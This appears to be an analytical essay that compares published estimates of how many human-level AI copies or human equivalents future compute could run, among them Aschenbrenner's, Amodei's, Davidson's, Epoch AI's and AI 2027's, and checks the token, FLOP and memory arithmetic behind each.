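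The factor of 60 overstates the gap because Epoch AI's digital workers do an eight-hour day, while its brains run for 24 hours. If the brains also work for eight hours a day, the same computing power is enough for 350,000 of them, and the gap shrinks to a factor of 20. With Byrnes's estimate of 10^14 FLOP/s per brain, the brain method gives 3.5 million workers, half of Epoch AI's median. The gap between the two methods is therefore smaller than the range of expert estimates of the brain's computing power.

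A more common mistake is to count an AI's reasoning twice by dividing the figure of 2.4 million to 24 million workers by a reasoning multiplier. That figure already accounts for reasoning, because METR's token counts include the reasoning that GPT-5 writes out before it answers.

The word method leaves out this reasoning. Getting 80 million workers requires assuming that GPT-5 needs no more tokens for a job than a person would think while doing it. METR's results show that it needs 3 to 33 times as many on software tasks. Dividing 80 million by those multipliers gives 24 million and 2.4 million, the same range as the task method.

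The brain method leaves this out too, but the correction is a ratio of FLOP instead of tokens. At 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token, GPT-5 uses between 8 × 10^16 and 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP on a day's worth of METR tasks. A brain at 10^15 FLOP/s would use 2.9 × 10^19 in a working day, at least six times as much. For these tasks, the correction raises the number of workers. If a harder job took a few hundred times as many tokens, the correction would lower the number.

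A prediction that human-level AI will need a hundred times more tokens can imply very different totals, depending on the baseline. A hundred times a person's inner speech is 24 million tokens a day, only three times the top of METR's range. A hundred times what GPT-5 used on METR's tasks is 80 million to 800 million tokens a day.

### Nights, weekends and speed

A copy can run for all 168 hours of the week, while a full-time employee works about 40, so one copy works the hours of about 4.2 employees. Greenblatt, in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*, rounds this ratio to 4 in a calculation that still arrives at only 20,000 human equivalents. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once. Li and Bye use the same ratio to convert these figures into the weekly hours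 of 140 million to 700 million employees.

This adjustment for working hours is easy to apply twice or to forget. Epoch AI's 7 million already includes most of it, because the study divides the tokens the fleet processes in 24 hours by those a person processes in eight. Accounting for people's weekends off as well raises the figure to about 10 million. Milkweed left the adjustment out. At half a chip-hour per hour of work, the roughly 4 million H100-equivalents installed by the end of 2024 could do 8 million hours of work every hour. Milkweed compared this with a billion knowledge workers and concluded that AI could add about 1% to their number. But those workers aren't at work every hour of the week, so the 8 million is equivalent to 34 million full-time jobs, or more than 3%.

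In practice, fewer copies than this would be busy at night, because customers send most of their requests at certain times of day and a company needs enough chips for the peaks. 01.me therefore assumes that chips in commercial service are in use half the time. Running a lab's own research overnight would fill some of the idle time.

Davidson suggested two further adjustments in a 2023 report on how fast AI might improve: a factor of 2 because AI doesn't lose motivation, and a factor of 10 because it thinks faster. The first is a guess, and it doesn't account for time that AI agents waste in ways people don't, such as by repeating a failed step. Applying the second to the fleet's daily token total would again double-count, because that total already includes the speed of the copies.

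But counting tokens can understate the value of speed. If each step of a proof depends on the one before, one copy that thinks at 50 times human speed could finish in a week what would take one person almost a year, while 50 copies at human speed would be little faster than one. The advantage disappears if every step requires a month-long laboratory experiment. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even with millions of virtual researchers, progress may depend on how well anyone can divide up their work and combine the results.

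### When AI and people have different strengths

A commenter on Greenblatt's post objected to the idea of human equivalents. The phrase suggests that a new model is like many additional people, which is only accurate if the model's strengths and weaknesses resemble a person's. AI might become very good at running many machine-learning experiments but stay poor at deep, step-by-step thought. Some people at MIRI, an AI safety organisation, expect something like this and worry that it would speed up work on making AI more powerful much more than work on keeping it safe. A single number of equivalent "researchers" would not show that the two kinds of work had sped up by different amounts.

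Greenblatt replied that he meant AI at least as good as the best human experts at everything. Such an AI can replace a person in any field, so the count is still a lower bound, even though the number of human equivalents will vary by field. The commenter pointed out that an AI could be 10% better than people at conceptual work and ten times better at work it can do quickly and in parallel. Greenblatt agreed that this would matter, but an AI with extra strengths does more than the count implies.

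Suppose a job is half programming and half planning, and an AI needs 1 million tokens for a day of programming and 9 million for a day of planning. A day of the mixed job then takes 5 million tokens, so OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens would do the work of 3.8 million people. The company can get at least that much by having its computers do the mixed job. It may do better by having them concentrate on programming, where the same tokens would do the work of 19 million people, and leaving the planning to humans. But if it needed only planners, it would get the work of 2.1 million, so 3.8 million is a lower bound for that mix of work, not for every use of the computers.

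If the AI couldn't plan at all, it could still do the programming of 19 million people, but it couldn't replace anyone in the mixed job. Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers are in this position, because they match people only on the tasks GPT-5 could do. Greenblatt accepts that the count doesn't necessarily make sense for AI at this stage. He adds that these earlier systems may be very important for judging the risks, since they could greatly speed up AI research before they can do much else.

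His reply therefore applies almost completely to the first human-level AI, but an AI that can do *nearly* any remote job may still fail at a few essential parts of some jobs. For the work the AI can do, a lower bound that holds however people use the computers must base its exchange rate on the tasks that need the most tokens. METR's hour-long software tasks are unlikely to be those tasks.

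## What totals have been published, and why do they differ so much?

The well-known totals differ partly because each answers a slightly different question. Davidson gives 300,000 copies of GPT-4, Karnofsky gives 300 million copy-years, and Epoch AI gives 7 million digital workers. Two of the most quoted totals come from Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, who both put their reasons in footnotes.

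### Aschenbrenner's 100 million

In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of Situational Awareness published in June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that by about 2027 AI companies could run the equivalent of perhaps 100 million human researchers. He assumed they would have "10s of millions" of chips, because he expected training clusters alone to exceed 10 million A100s (the Nvidia chip that preceded the H100) and the fleets that serve customers to be larger still.

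Aschenbrenner used prices to estimate how many tokens a chip could produce. GPT-4 Turbo cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens, so a dollar bought 33,000 tokens. An A100 rented for about $1 an hour, so he assumed that each chip would produce 33,000 tokens an hour. His total of a trillion tokens an hour implies 30 million chips. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour, so a trillion tokens an hour would match 167 million people. He rounded this up to 200 million, then halved it to 100 million because a company would want half its chips for experiments; without the rounding, the result would be 83 million.

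Some parts of this estimate are cautious. The $0.03 price has to cover more than chip rental, so an A100 can probably produce more than 33,000 tokens an hour. His human equivalents also work day and night, so 83 million of them would fill about 350 million full-time jobs.

The calculation applies the price of a 2024 model to a much better model in 2027, so it holds only if the cost per token stays flat. Aschenbrenner expected this partly because GPT-4 cost less in 2024 than GPT-3 had at its release, and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro outperformed the original GPT-4 at about a tenth of the price. He also argued from the Chinchilla rule, under which a ten-thousandfold increase in "effective" training compute makes the model a hundred times as large. He attributed about half of that increase (measured in powers of ten) to better algorithms, which would make each unit of computation a hundred times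 as productive. If those algorithms also made the model a hundred times cheaper to run, the savings would offset the cost of its larger size.

That last condition is hard to meet, because an algorithm that lets a model learn from less text reduces the compute needed to train the model but not to run it. If the hundredfold saving came equally from needing fewer parameters and needing less text, each token would take ten times as much compute as before. Aschenbrenner acknowledged that training improvements don't always carry over to running a model, but noted that developers also find savings that apply only to running one.

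The weakest step in his estimate is converting tokens into people at 100 tokens a minute per person. He recognised that future models would use more tokens on reasoning and thought this rate already covered that, but it is based on inner speech and leaves out the extra tokens an AI needs. On METR's software tasks, GPT-5 used 17 to 167 times as many tokens per hour of human work as his rate assumes. At GPT-5's rates, half of his trillion tokens an hour would do the work of 500,000 to 5 million people.

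Situational Awareness also describes trading copies for speed. Aschenbrenner borrowed a rule from the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, under which *k*³ copies can be replaced by one copy that runs *k*² times as fast. With *k* at about 5, he said, a company could run a million researchers at 100 times human speed instead of 100 million at 5 times. But the 100 million are human equivalents, and 20 million copies running at 5 times human speed would supply them. Applying the rule to 20 million copies leaves about 200,000 at 100 times human speed, with roughly a fifth of the original total output. He also predicted 100 million researchers at 100 times human speed soon afterwards, or 10 billion human equivalents, but that depends on the AI researchers first finding very large improvements in efficiency.

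### Amodei's millions of instances

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei defined "powerful AI" partly by how many copies could run at once. The computers used to train it could run millions of instances, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He called this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

In his footnote, he defends only the speed. AI systems in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about 20. An average person takes about two minutes to read a 500-word page and almost ten to type one, so the AI was about 60 times as fast at reading and 30 times as fast at writing. But writing a page in 20 seconds means producing about 33 tokens a second, which is only four times Epoch AI's estimate of the speed of human thought. For work that is mostly thinking, 10 to 100 times human speed is therefore too high unless the AI needs fewer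 tokens than a person.

Amodei said only that his figure of "millions" of instances matched the cluster sizes projected for about 2027. Epoch AI projects that the largest training run of 2027 will use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. If that run took 100 days and followed the Chinchilla rule, the cluster could afterwards process 40 million tokens a second, enough for 1.2 million instances at 33 tokens a second. Developers now train smaller models on more text than the rule recommends, which raises the number of instances, so "millions" is reasonable.

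Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* repeated the definition word for word and added a new number. He asked readers to imagine 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027 and taking ten cognitive actions for every one of ours. Fortune (2026) reported the 50 million alongside the millions of instances, but neither figure follows from the other. Fifty million people at ten times human speed would do the work of 500 million people, while 1.2 million instances at 10 to 100 times human speed would do the work of 12 million to 120 million people.

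### Davidson's 3 trillion

The largest number in this literature, about 3 trillion copies, comes from an illustrative case in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023), a report on how quickly AI might go from doing a fifth of cognitive work to doing all of it. In that case, training human-level AI takes 10^36 FLOP, a tenth of all the computation available in the world that year. Another tenth, also 10^36 FLOP, goes to running the AI on software research. Each copy needs 10^16 FLOP/s, so the second tenth provides 10^20 seconds of running time, enough to run about 3 trillion copies for a year.

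Davidson was arguing that nobody would wait for such an expensive model, not offering a forecast. A developer with enough computing power for trillions of copies could reach human-level AI sooner by training a weaker model and letting each copy use far more computation. Far fewer copies could then run at once.

The same 10^36 appears in the first part of the *Takeoff speeds report* as Davidson's median for the training requirement, measured by what training would take with 2020 algorithms. If these are ordinary FLOP, a world total of 10^37 in a year would need about 300 trillion H100s running at full speed. If algorithms had become a million times more efficient, 300 million would be enough. But the total of 3 trillion copies would then still hold only if running a copy also took a million times less compute. If each copy still took 10^16 FLOP/s, the total would be 3 million.

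Davidson's simulations, elsewhere in the report, give less extreme results. In them, the world is usually close to being able to run a billion copies when it first trains human-level AI, and it can run 10 billion within two years. He chose 10 billion as the point where AI's combined cognitive abilities would clearly exceed humanity's.

### Five methods, from 8,000 to 6 billion

In November 2024, participants in an AI safety course from BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, posted a study on LessWrong that compared several methods. They used Epoch AI's projection that the largest training run of 2030 would take about 2 × 10^29 FLOP, and assumed that every run lasts 100 days. The training cluster would then perform about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP/s. For human speed, they mostly used four rates, ranging from 1.2 tokens a second for typing to Davidson's 10 words (13 tokens) a second.

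The lowest totals come from assuming a fixed ratio between the compute used for training and the compute needed per token. GPT-3's ratio was about 900 billion to 1. Using that ratio gives 7,800 to 90,000 human equivalents, whatever the size of the training run, because a cluster ten times as powerful would run a model that needs ten times as much compute per token.

This assumption is much stranger than it looks. The ratio is simply three times the number of training tokens, so fixing it at GPT-3's value means that the AI of 2030 trains on the same 300 billion tokens as GPT-3, and all the extra compute goes into making it bigger. The model would have about 100 quadrillion parameters, compared with 41 trillion under the Chinchilla rule. The study calls this method its least appealing, and it deserves almost no weight. (The study also tries GPT-4's ratio, which it gives as 59.7 billion to 1.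 The correct figure from its own inputs is about 6 trillion, although the resulting populations are right.)

Aschenbrenner's assumption is the other extreme, *flat cost*, which means that the cost per token never rises. The study estimated from ChatGPT's user numbers that OpenAI was producing 9 million tokens a second, the output of 675,000 people at Davidson's rate. It then multiplied that by the growth in training runs from GPT-4 to 2030, about 9,000-fold, to get the output of 6.1 billion people. This also assumes that the fleet serving customers grows as fast as the largest training run.

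The *brain* method uses Carlsmith's figure of 10^15 FLOP/s for each copy, which gives a total of 22 million copies for 2030. It assumes that developers will by then be able to run AI as efficiently as a brain, regardless of how they trained it.

For the chip method, the study started with an estimate that one H100 can produce 256 tokens a second with GPT-4. A Chinchilla-style model trained with 10,000 times the compute would be 100 times as large, so it would produce 2.56 tokens a second. At that rate, one company's 102 million H100-equivalents in 2030 could run 20 million to 225 million human equivalents. Chips less limited by memory speed could raise the range to 65 million to 750 million.

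The fifth method adjusts the others for *capability per token*, which is the inverse of the reasoning multiplier. An AI that needs ten times as many tokens as a person has a capability per token of 0.1. The study's tables correctly multiply the population by 0.1, but its printed formula is the wrong way round:

**compute ÷ (inference per AGI × capability per token)**

That formula would give a less capable AI a larger population, because it puts capability per token in the denominator instead of the numerator. The adjusted table also mixes two conversion rates. It is supposed to use human reading speed throughout, but its flat-cost column starts from the 6.1 billion that the study calculated with Davidson's faster rate.

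The study also gives the rule for training compute as 2ND and credits it to Kaplan and colleagues, whose rule is actually 6ND. This error doesn't affect anything that follows. The study quotes Davidson's estimate of 500 billion parameters for GPT-4, which comes from the correct rule, whereas 2ND would have given about 870 billion.

At the end, the study averages every estimate it printed and gets 2.8 billion. This average is of little use because it combines methods that contradict one another. Cost per token can't both stay flat and rise in proportion to training compute. The average also mixes results for different years and depends on how many estimates each method happened to have. The flat-cost method's ten yearly forecasts make up about 98% of the sum, and the last of them, 38.6 billion for 2035, makes up almost two-fifths. Removing the ten highest and ten lowest estimates cuts the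 average 46-fold, to 61 million. The study then multiplies both averages by 24, to allow for AI that runs around the clock, four competing projects and a switch of training computers to running models, and gets 67 billion and 1.5 billion.

A better approach would be to decide how likely each assumption is, for one particular year, and weight the results accordingly.

### A newer estimate

In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) applied Epoch AI's approach to researchers. They estimated that OpenAI alone could generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In the RE-Bench tests, AI agents wrote an average of 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. The team treated that as one researcher's daily output, which gave a total of 20 million researchers. They allowed for a tenfold error in either direction, giving a range of 2 million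 to 200 million.

The 500,000 tokens are what the agents wrote in the time available, whether or not they finished what a person would have. That figure leaves out the 29 million tokens they read. If reading cost as much as writing, 10 trillion tokens would be enough for only 340,000 researchers. Rereading costs much less than writing, but the true number could easily be in the lower half of the paper's range. The paper also makes Aschenbrenner's flat-cost assumption, that an AI with expert-level research skills would cost about as much to run as today's models. Its result isn't independent of the earlier ones, because it follows Epoch AI's method and Davidson is one of its 22 authors.

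### The estimates side by side

The table gives the inputs behind each total. AI 2027's count of hundreds of thousands is missing because it involves more steps.

| Estimate | Date | Computing power | Cost of running | Exchange rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 2022 | 10^30 FLOP, one training run | 10^14 FLOP/s per copy | One copy is one worker | 300 million copy-years |
| Davidson's GPT-4 | 2023 | 3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, training cluster | 10^12 FLOP per token | 10 tokens a second | 300,000 copies |
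| Davidson's illustrative case | 2023 | 10^36 FLOP, a tenth of the world's year | 10^16 FLOP/s per copy | One copy is one worker | 3 trillion copies for a year |
| Finnveden's lower bound | 2023 | A quarter of the world's AI chips | 2.2 × 10^13 FLOP per token | 50 tokens a second per stream | 500,000 streams |
| Aschenbrenner, Situational Awareness | 2024 | About 30 million A100s, half of them used | $0.03 per 1,000 tokens | 100 tokens a minute | 100 million human equivalents |
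| Amodei | 2024 | A training cluster of about 2027 | Not stated | 10 to 100 times human speed | Millions of copies |
| BlueDot study, for 2030 | 2024 | A cluster or fleet of 2030 | Varies by method | 1.2 to 13 tokens a second, or one brain | 8,000 to 6 billion human equivalents |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | OpenAI's fleet, 19 trillion tokens a day | 1 to 6 × 10^11 FLOP per token | Thinking speed combined with METR's tasks | 7 million digital workers |
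| Chan and colleagues | 2026 | OpenAI's fleet, 10 trillion tokens a day | Same as today's models | 500,000 tokens a workday | 20 million researchers |

### Changing one assumption at a time

We can see which inputs matter most by starting from one set of assumptions and changing them one at a time. We start with the training run projected for 2030, 2 × 10^29 FLOP over 100 days, and assume the model follows the Chinchilla rule. The cluster could then process 280 million tokens a second if it ran the model as efficiently as it trained it. At 10 tokens a second per person, that is 28 million human equivalents working at once.

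| What changes | New assumption | Human equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | | 28 million |
| Cost per token | Stays at Davidson's figure for GPT-4 | 2.3 billion |
| Cost per token | Rises in proportion to training compute, from GPT-3 | 10,000 |
| Exchange rate | Typing, 1.2 tokens a second | 240 million |
| Exchange rate | METR's tasks, 100,000 tokens an hour | 10 million |
| Exchange rate | METR's tasks, 1 million tokens an hour | 1 million |
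| Training run | 4 × 10^27 FLOP, projected for 2027 | 4 million |
| Training run | 1.8 × 10^30 FLOP, projected for 2035 | 85 million |

Compute per token changes the total most, by a factor of more than 200,000, but nearly all of that comes from the fixed ratio, which implies a model that nobody would build. Without the fixed ratio, choosing between flat compute per token and the Chinchilla rule changes the total by a factor of about 80. The exchange rate then matters most, with a factor of 240 between typing and the most token-intensive of METR's tasks. The size of the training run matters least. It grows more than 400-fold between 2027 and 2035, but the number of human equivalents grows only 21-fold because larger models take more compute to run.

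Forecasts that make different assumptions about compute per token also diverge more as training runs grow. If compute per token stays flat, the number of copies grows in proportion to the size of the training run, whereas under the Chinchilla rule it grows with the square root. For 2027, the flat assumption gives 46 million human equivalents, about 11 times the 4 million that the Chinchilla rule gives. For 2035, it gives 21 billion, about 245 times the Chinchilla rule's 85 million.

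So far, assuming that computation per token stays flat has been the better guess. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 needs at most 600 billion FLOP per token, less than Davidson assumed for GPT-4. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that the price of reaching a given level of ability has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, but this is weaker evidence about the first human-level AI, which will be at a new level of ability. It mainly suggests that the number of copies could rise quickly afterwards, even on the same chips.

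All the rows assume that the AI runs only on the cluster that trained it. A commenter on the BlueDot study objected that a company with human-level AI could turn rented computing power into revenue, so it would outbid other customers until AI was running on most of the world's chips. The study had argued that rivals would compete for those chips, or that a government would keep the AI on its own computers for security. The commenter replied that if two rivals both had human-level AI, the chips would run human-level AI no matter which rival won the bidding. Renting more chips after training increases the number of copies more than a larger training run does, because it doesn't make the model bigger. A company that trained its AI on a tenth of the world's chips could run ten times as many copies by renting the rest.

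## How did AI 2027 arrive at hundreds of thousands of copies?

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people at every kind of mental work by the end of 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander. The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that uses its own models to speed up its research.

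In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of a model called Agent-3 in March 2027, each thinking at 30 times human speed. By June it runs 250,000. In September it runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. Each copy of Agent-4 thinks at about 50 times human speed, so it does about a year of thinking every week.

*AI 2027* treats the 200,000 copies in March as equal to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working 30 times as fast, or four copies per coder. A footnote, however, allows about eight copies per coder, which would make only 25,000 coders. Working nonstop at 30 times human speed, even they would put in the hours of about 3 million full-time employees.

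### Six per cent of one company's chips

The numbers come from AI 2027's compute supplement, which Dean wrote. He estimated that the world had 10 million H100-equivalents in March 2025 and projected 100 million by the end of 2027, a growth rate of about 2.25-fold a year. He got that rate by multiplying the yearly growth in performance for a given chip size (1.35-fold) by the yearly growth in the total chip area produced (1.65-fold). He expected packaging and fast memory, rather than silicon, to limit production, because AI chips took up at most 3% of the most advanced silicon production in 2023.

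Dean expected the leading company's share of this computing power to rise from about 5% in 2024 to between 15% and 20% at the end of 2027. This bold guess has held up fairly well. OpenAI and Anthropic have been adding compute faster than the industry as a whole, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts, compared with Dean's projection of about 10.

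AI 2027 projects that the leading company will have an average of 15 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027. The company uses 35% of them for research experiments, 22% to generate training data, 20% for training, 13% to serve customers and 4% for monitoring. Running the AI researchers takes the remaining 6%, or 900,000 H100-equivalents, which AI 2027 rounds up to a million.

Dean keeps this share low because AI researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and running more of them would leave too few chips for experiments. In his figures for the last quarter, each copy has about nine H100-equivalents for experiments. If the company doubled the number of copies by taking chips away from experiments, each would have fewer than four. Even nine is less than it sounds, because a copy that thinks 30 times as fast as a person also comes up with experiments faster.

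The same shortage limits progress in the story. In September, 300,000 copies running at 50 times human speed do as much thinking as 15 million people working around the clock, but they speed up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress only about 50-fold. Earlier, in March, the speed-up is only fourfold.

Dean calls his breakdown of the company's computing power a best guess, not an informed forecast, and the 6% greatly affects the result. A company that used all its chips to run the model could run 17 times as many copies. For early 2027, that would raise Dean's 300,000 copies to 5 million, in line with Amodei's "millions of instances".

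The headline numbers also leave out the copies that serve customers and count only those doing OpenBrain's own research. In July, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini, which costs a tenth as much to run as Agent-3. Dean allots 18% of the company's computing power to customers in that quarter, about 2.2 million H100-equivalents. If those chips ran only Agent-3-mini, and ran it as efficiently as the research chips run Agent-3, there would be about 14 million copies.

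### Why memory limits the number of copies

To calculate how many copies the chips could run, Dean first needed the size of the model. He expected a training run of 2 × 10^28 FLOP, a thousand times GPT-4's, to finish in early 2027. He started from an estimate of 200 billion active parameters for GPT-4o, a later and smaller version of GPT-4, and multiplied it by the square root of a thousand. This gives 6.3 trillion, which he rounded up to 10 trillion. The Chinchilla rule gives 13 trillion for the same training run, so 10 trillion is reasonable. He then assumed the model would shrink to 5 trillion parameters in the third quarter and 2 trillion in the fourth, as the AI researchers found ways to get the same ability from a smaller model.

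The copies on a chip share one set of parameters, but each needs memory for its own context, the record of its text so far, so the chip's memory size limits how many copies fit. The chip has to read the parameters and contexts again for every new token, so the copies can write only as fast as the memory's speed allows.

For this reason, Dean measured the company's capacity by memory speed instead of FLOP/s. He imagined a chip that the company would design for running models in 2027, with AI doing much of the design work. Each chip has the computing power of 100 H100s but the memory speed of 200, at 720 TB (trillion bytes) a second, and has 17.8 TB of memory. The company has 4,000 of them for its AI researchers in the first quarter and 10,000 in the last.

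At 4 bits per parameter, a 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 TB. Dean set aside another 1.8 TB for other purposes, which leaves 11 TB for stored contexts.

He assumed that each copy has an average of 20,000 tokens in its context, and that the model has 250 layers with a width of 50,000. For each token, every layer stores two numbers per unit of width, and at 4 bits each number takes half a byte:

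**20,000 × 250 × 50,000 × 2 × 0.5 bytes = 250 GB per copy**

Dean used 25 GB per copy, after dividing by ten to allow for grouped-query attention, a technique in which several parts of a layer share the same stored numbers. At that size, 440 copies fit on a chip, so 1,000 chips can hold 440,000. Without that reduction, they could hold only 44,000.

Dean's description of the chip contains an error. He gives it 360 stacks of memory with 24 GB each, which would total only 8.6 TB. The larger figure is probably right, since the 16-layer stacks in his other chips hold 64 GB each, so a 12-layer stack like this one should hold about 48 GB. If the chip did have only 8.6 TB, it would have room for about 70 copies instead of 440. Halving the memory reduces the number of copies by much more than half because the parameters take up 5 TB either way.

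### Fewer copies, or slower ones

A chip running 440 copies has to read 5 TB of parameters and 11 TB of stored contexts, or 16 TB in total, to write one token for every copy. At 720 TB a second, it can do this 45 times a second. A thousand chips can therefore run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second, which is about 3.4 times human speed by Dean's standard of 10 words a second.

At the other extreme, ten chips share one set of parameters and serve only ten copies. They read about 5.3 TB for each round of tokens and can together read 7,200 TB a second, so they can complete roughly 1,350 rounds a second. A thousand chips arranged this way run 1,000 copies at about 100 times human speed. Both of Dean's calculations are correct given his assumptions, though the faster one also requires that the ten chips lose no time passing data to one another.

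The numbers in his quarterly table lie between these extremes. For early 2027, he gives 300,000 copies running at 230 tokens a second on 4,000 chips. These figures fit his memory formula if every four chips share one set of parameters and serve 300 copies. To generate one token for each copy, the four chips read 5 TB of parameters and 7.5 TB of contexts. At 2,880 TB a second, they can do this 230 times a second.

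| Arrangement of 1,000 chips | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Total tokens a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One chip for every 440 copies | 440,000 | 45 | 20 million |
| Four chips for every 300 copies | 75,000 | 230 | 17 million |
| Ten chips for every 10 copies | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.4 million |

Going from 45 to 230 tokens a second makes each copy five times as fast and reduces total output by only 13%. Under Steinhardt's rule, which Aschenbrenner used, the same speedup would have reduced it by more than half. Going from 230 to 1,350 reduces output by over 90%, because the chips then spend nearly all their time reading parameters for only ten copies.

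Dean guessed that the company would value more copies and faster copies about equally. He expected it to favour speed more in 2028, as additional copies became less useful. The story already has fewer, faster copies than the supplement in March, but the total output is similar. Its 200,000 copies at 30 times human speed would write about 80 million tokens a second, compared with 69 million in the supplement for that quarter. The September figures are also close, within about 10% of each other.

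Some evidence suggests that speeds like these are realistic. In one experiment, Anthropic spent about $22 an hour on each of its automated researchers. A note in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong discussion, calculates from the model's prices that this would buy at most a million tokens an hour, or about 280 a second. That is 21 times Dean's human speed. But this is an upper limit based on price, so it doesn't show how fast the researchers actually ran.

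The company might also be able to hold a large model and many contexts without Dean's imagined chip. In a discussion on *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform*, a commenter pointed out that DeepSeek-V3's smallest recommended setup for generating text uses 320 chips in 40 servers. If these are H800s, they have 25.6 TB of memory in total. The commenter took this as evidence that engineers can run a model efficiently across many servers, even though the connections between servers are slower than those inside one.

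The average context of 20,000 tokens is harder to defend, because that is about 15,000 words, which is short for an agent that works on a large program for days. With 200,000 tokens, each copy would need 250 GB even after compression. Four chips would then have room for 236 copies instead of 300. They would also have to read 64 TB for every round of tokens, which would slow each copy from 230 tokens a second to 45. Total output would fall to less than a sixth. Better compression could reverse this, so estimates like this depend on the compression method, a design detail that outsiders often can't see.

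### More arithmetic than the chips can do

Compute, like memory, limits the number of copies. A model with 10 trillion parameters needs 2 × 10^13 FLOP per token, so 300,000 copies at 230 tokens a second need about 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP/s. Dean allocates them 400,000 H100-equivalents, which can do only 4 × 10^20 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, even at full utilisation. The table compares the compute needed with the compute available for each quarter of 2027.

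| Quarter | Copies | Tokens a second per copy | Parameters | FLOP/s needed | FLOP/s available at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 230 | 10 trillion | 1.4 × 10^21 | 4 × 10^20 |
| Second | 400,000 | 290 | 10 trillion | 2.3 × 10^21 | 6 × 10^20 |
| Third | 500,000 | 360 | 5 trillion | 1.8 × 10^21 | 8 × 10^20 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 430 | 2 trillion | 1.0 × 10^21 | 1 × 10^21 |

The rule that a cluster can process 3D/T tokens a second after training also suggests that the early figures are too high. Dean's training run would use about 1.9 million H100-equivalents for a year, and by that rule the same chips could afterwards process about 32 million tokens a second. Dean gets 69 million from roughly a fifth as many chips.

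Lower-precision arithmetic would narrow the gap but probably not close it. The doubling in speed at 8 bits still leaves the first quarter short by a factor of 1.7. If the 2027 chip doubles its speed again at 4 bits, it would need 86% utilisation to do the work. That is too optimistic, since the best fit in Epoch AI's tests of Kimi K2.5 was 65%. At 65%, the chips could run about 225,000 copies at 230 tokens a second.

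Dean assumes 4 bits in his text but lists 8 in his table. The speeds in the table are consistent only with 4 bits. At 8 bits, the parameters and contexts would need twice as much memory, and the same 300,000 copies would run at half the speed.

A sparse model is another possible solution. Dean counts parameters in "dense-equivalents", so a sparse model counts as 10 trillion if it costs as much to run as an ordinary model of that size. His example has 20 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 2.5 trillion. It needs a quarter as much arithmetic as an ordinary 10-trillion-parameter model, so the chips could run it at 43% utilisation with 8-bit arithmetic. However, all 20 trillion parameters have to be in memory, and with hundreds of copies running, the chips will use nearly all of them in every round. Even stored at 4 bits, they take up 10 TB instead of 5, and the speed falls from 230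 tokens a second to about 165.

So Dean's count for early 2027 may be too high, but probably by less than a factor of two if the chips can use 4-bit numbers or the model is sparse. With an ordinary model at 16 bits and 65% utilisation, the count would be more than five times too high.

By the end of the year, the model has only 2 trillion parameters, so arithmetic is no longer the problem. But the supplement contains two counts for this period. The table has 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second each, while the summary has about a million at 50 times human speed, or roughly 670 tokens a second each. The summary's copies would therefore produce 2.6 times as much text on the same 6% of the company's computing power.

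The table and the summary may differ because they assume different amounts of memory for each copy's stored context. The table's speed for the last quarter roughly fits the memory formula if each copy still needs 25 GB, even though the model has shrunk to a fifth of its earlier size. A smaller model would normally have fewer or narrower layers and store less for each token. If each copy needed only about 10 GB, the chips could run a million copies at the summary's speed. Dean doesn't explain the discrepancy, and the table is the safer source because most of its inputs are stated.

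Epoch AI's later work gives an outside check on the number of copies per chip. Dean's table implies 0.6 to 0.75 copies per H100-equivalent, or 60 million to 75 million copies on all the chips he expected the world to have by the end of 2027. Epoch AI estimated that the supply of fast memory could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents, a range that includes Dean's totals. The same memory could run billions of agents if they used efficient open models.

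### What the authors have changed since

AI 2027 has revised its forecasts several times, mostly by changing the dates. When it was published, 2027 was its single most likely year, but its median estimates were already somewhat later. In July 2025, it pushed back its median date for AI that can replace the best human coders by a year and a half.

In December 2025, AI Futures (2025), the research group behind AI 2027, replaced the model used for its dates. The old coding milestone specified a number of copies. It required an AI that could match the output of a company with 30 copies of each of its coders, all as good as its best coder and working at 30 times normal speed. The new milestone only requires that AI can replace the company's whole coding staff, however many copies that takes.

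With median settings, the new model predicted the old milestone for the end of 2031, about five years later than the comparable version of the old model. Slower growth in the leading company's computing power and staff accounted for about one year of the delay. Another year came from treating computing power for experiments as a separate input to progress, which the old model for predicting this milestone had left out. Most of the rest came from expecting less help from AI before it could fully automate coding.

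Early in 2026, AI Futures compared its predictions for 2025 with what had happened and found that AI had progressed at 58% to 66% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the period from fully automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* moved that period back, to between mid-2028 and mid-2030, because AI Futures expected training compute and the number of human researchers to grow more slowly.

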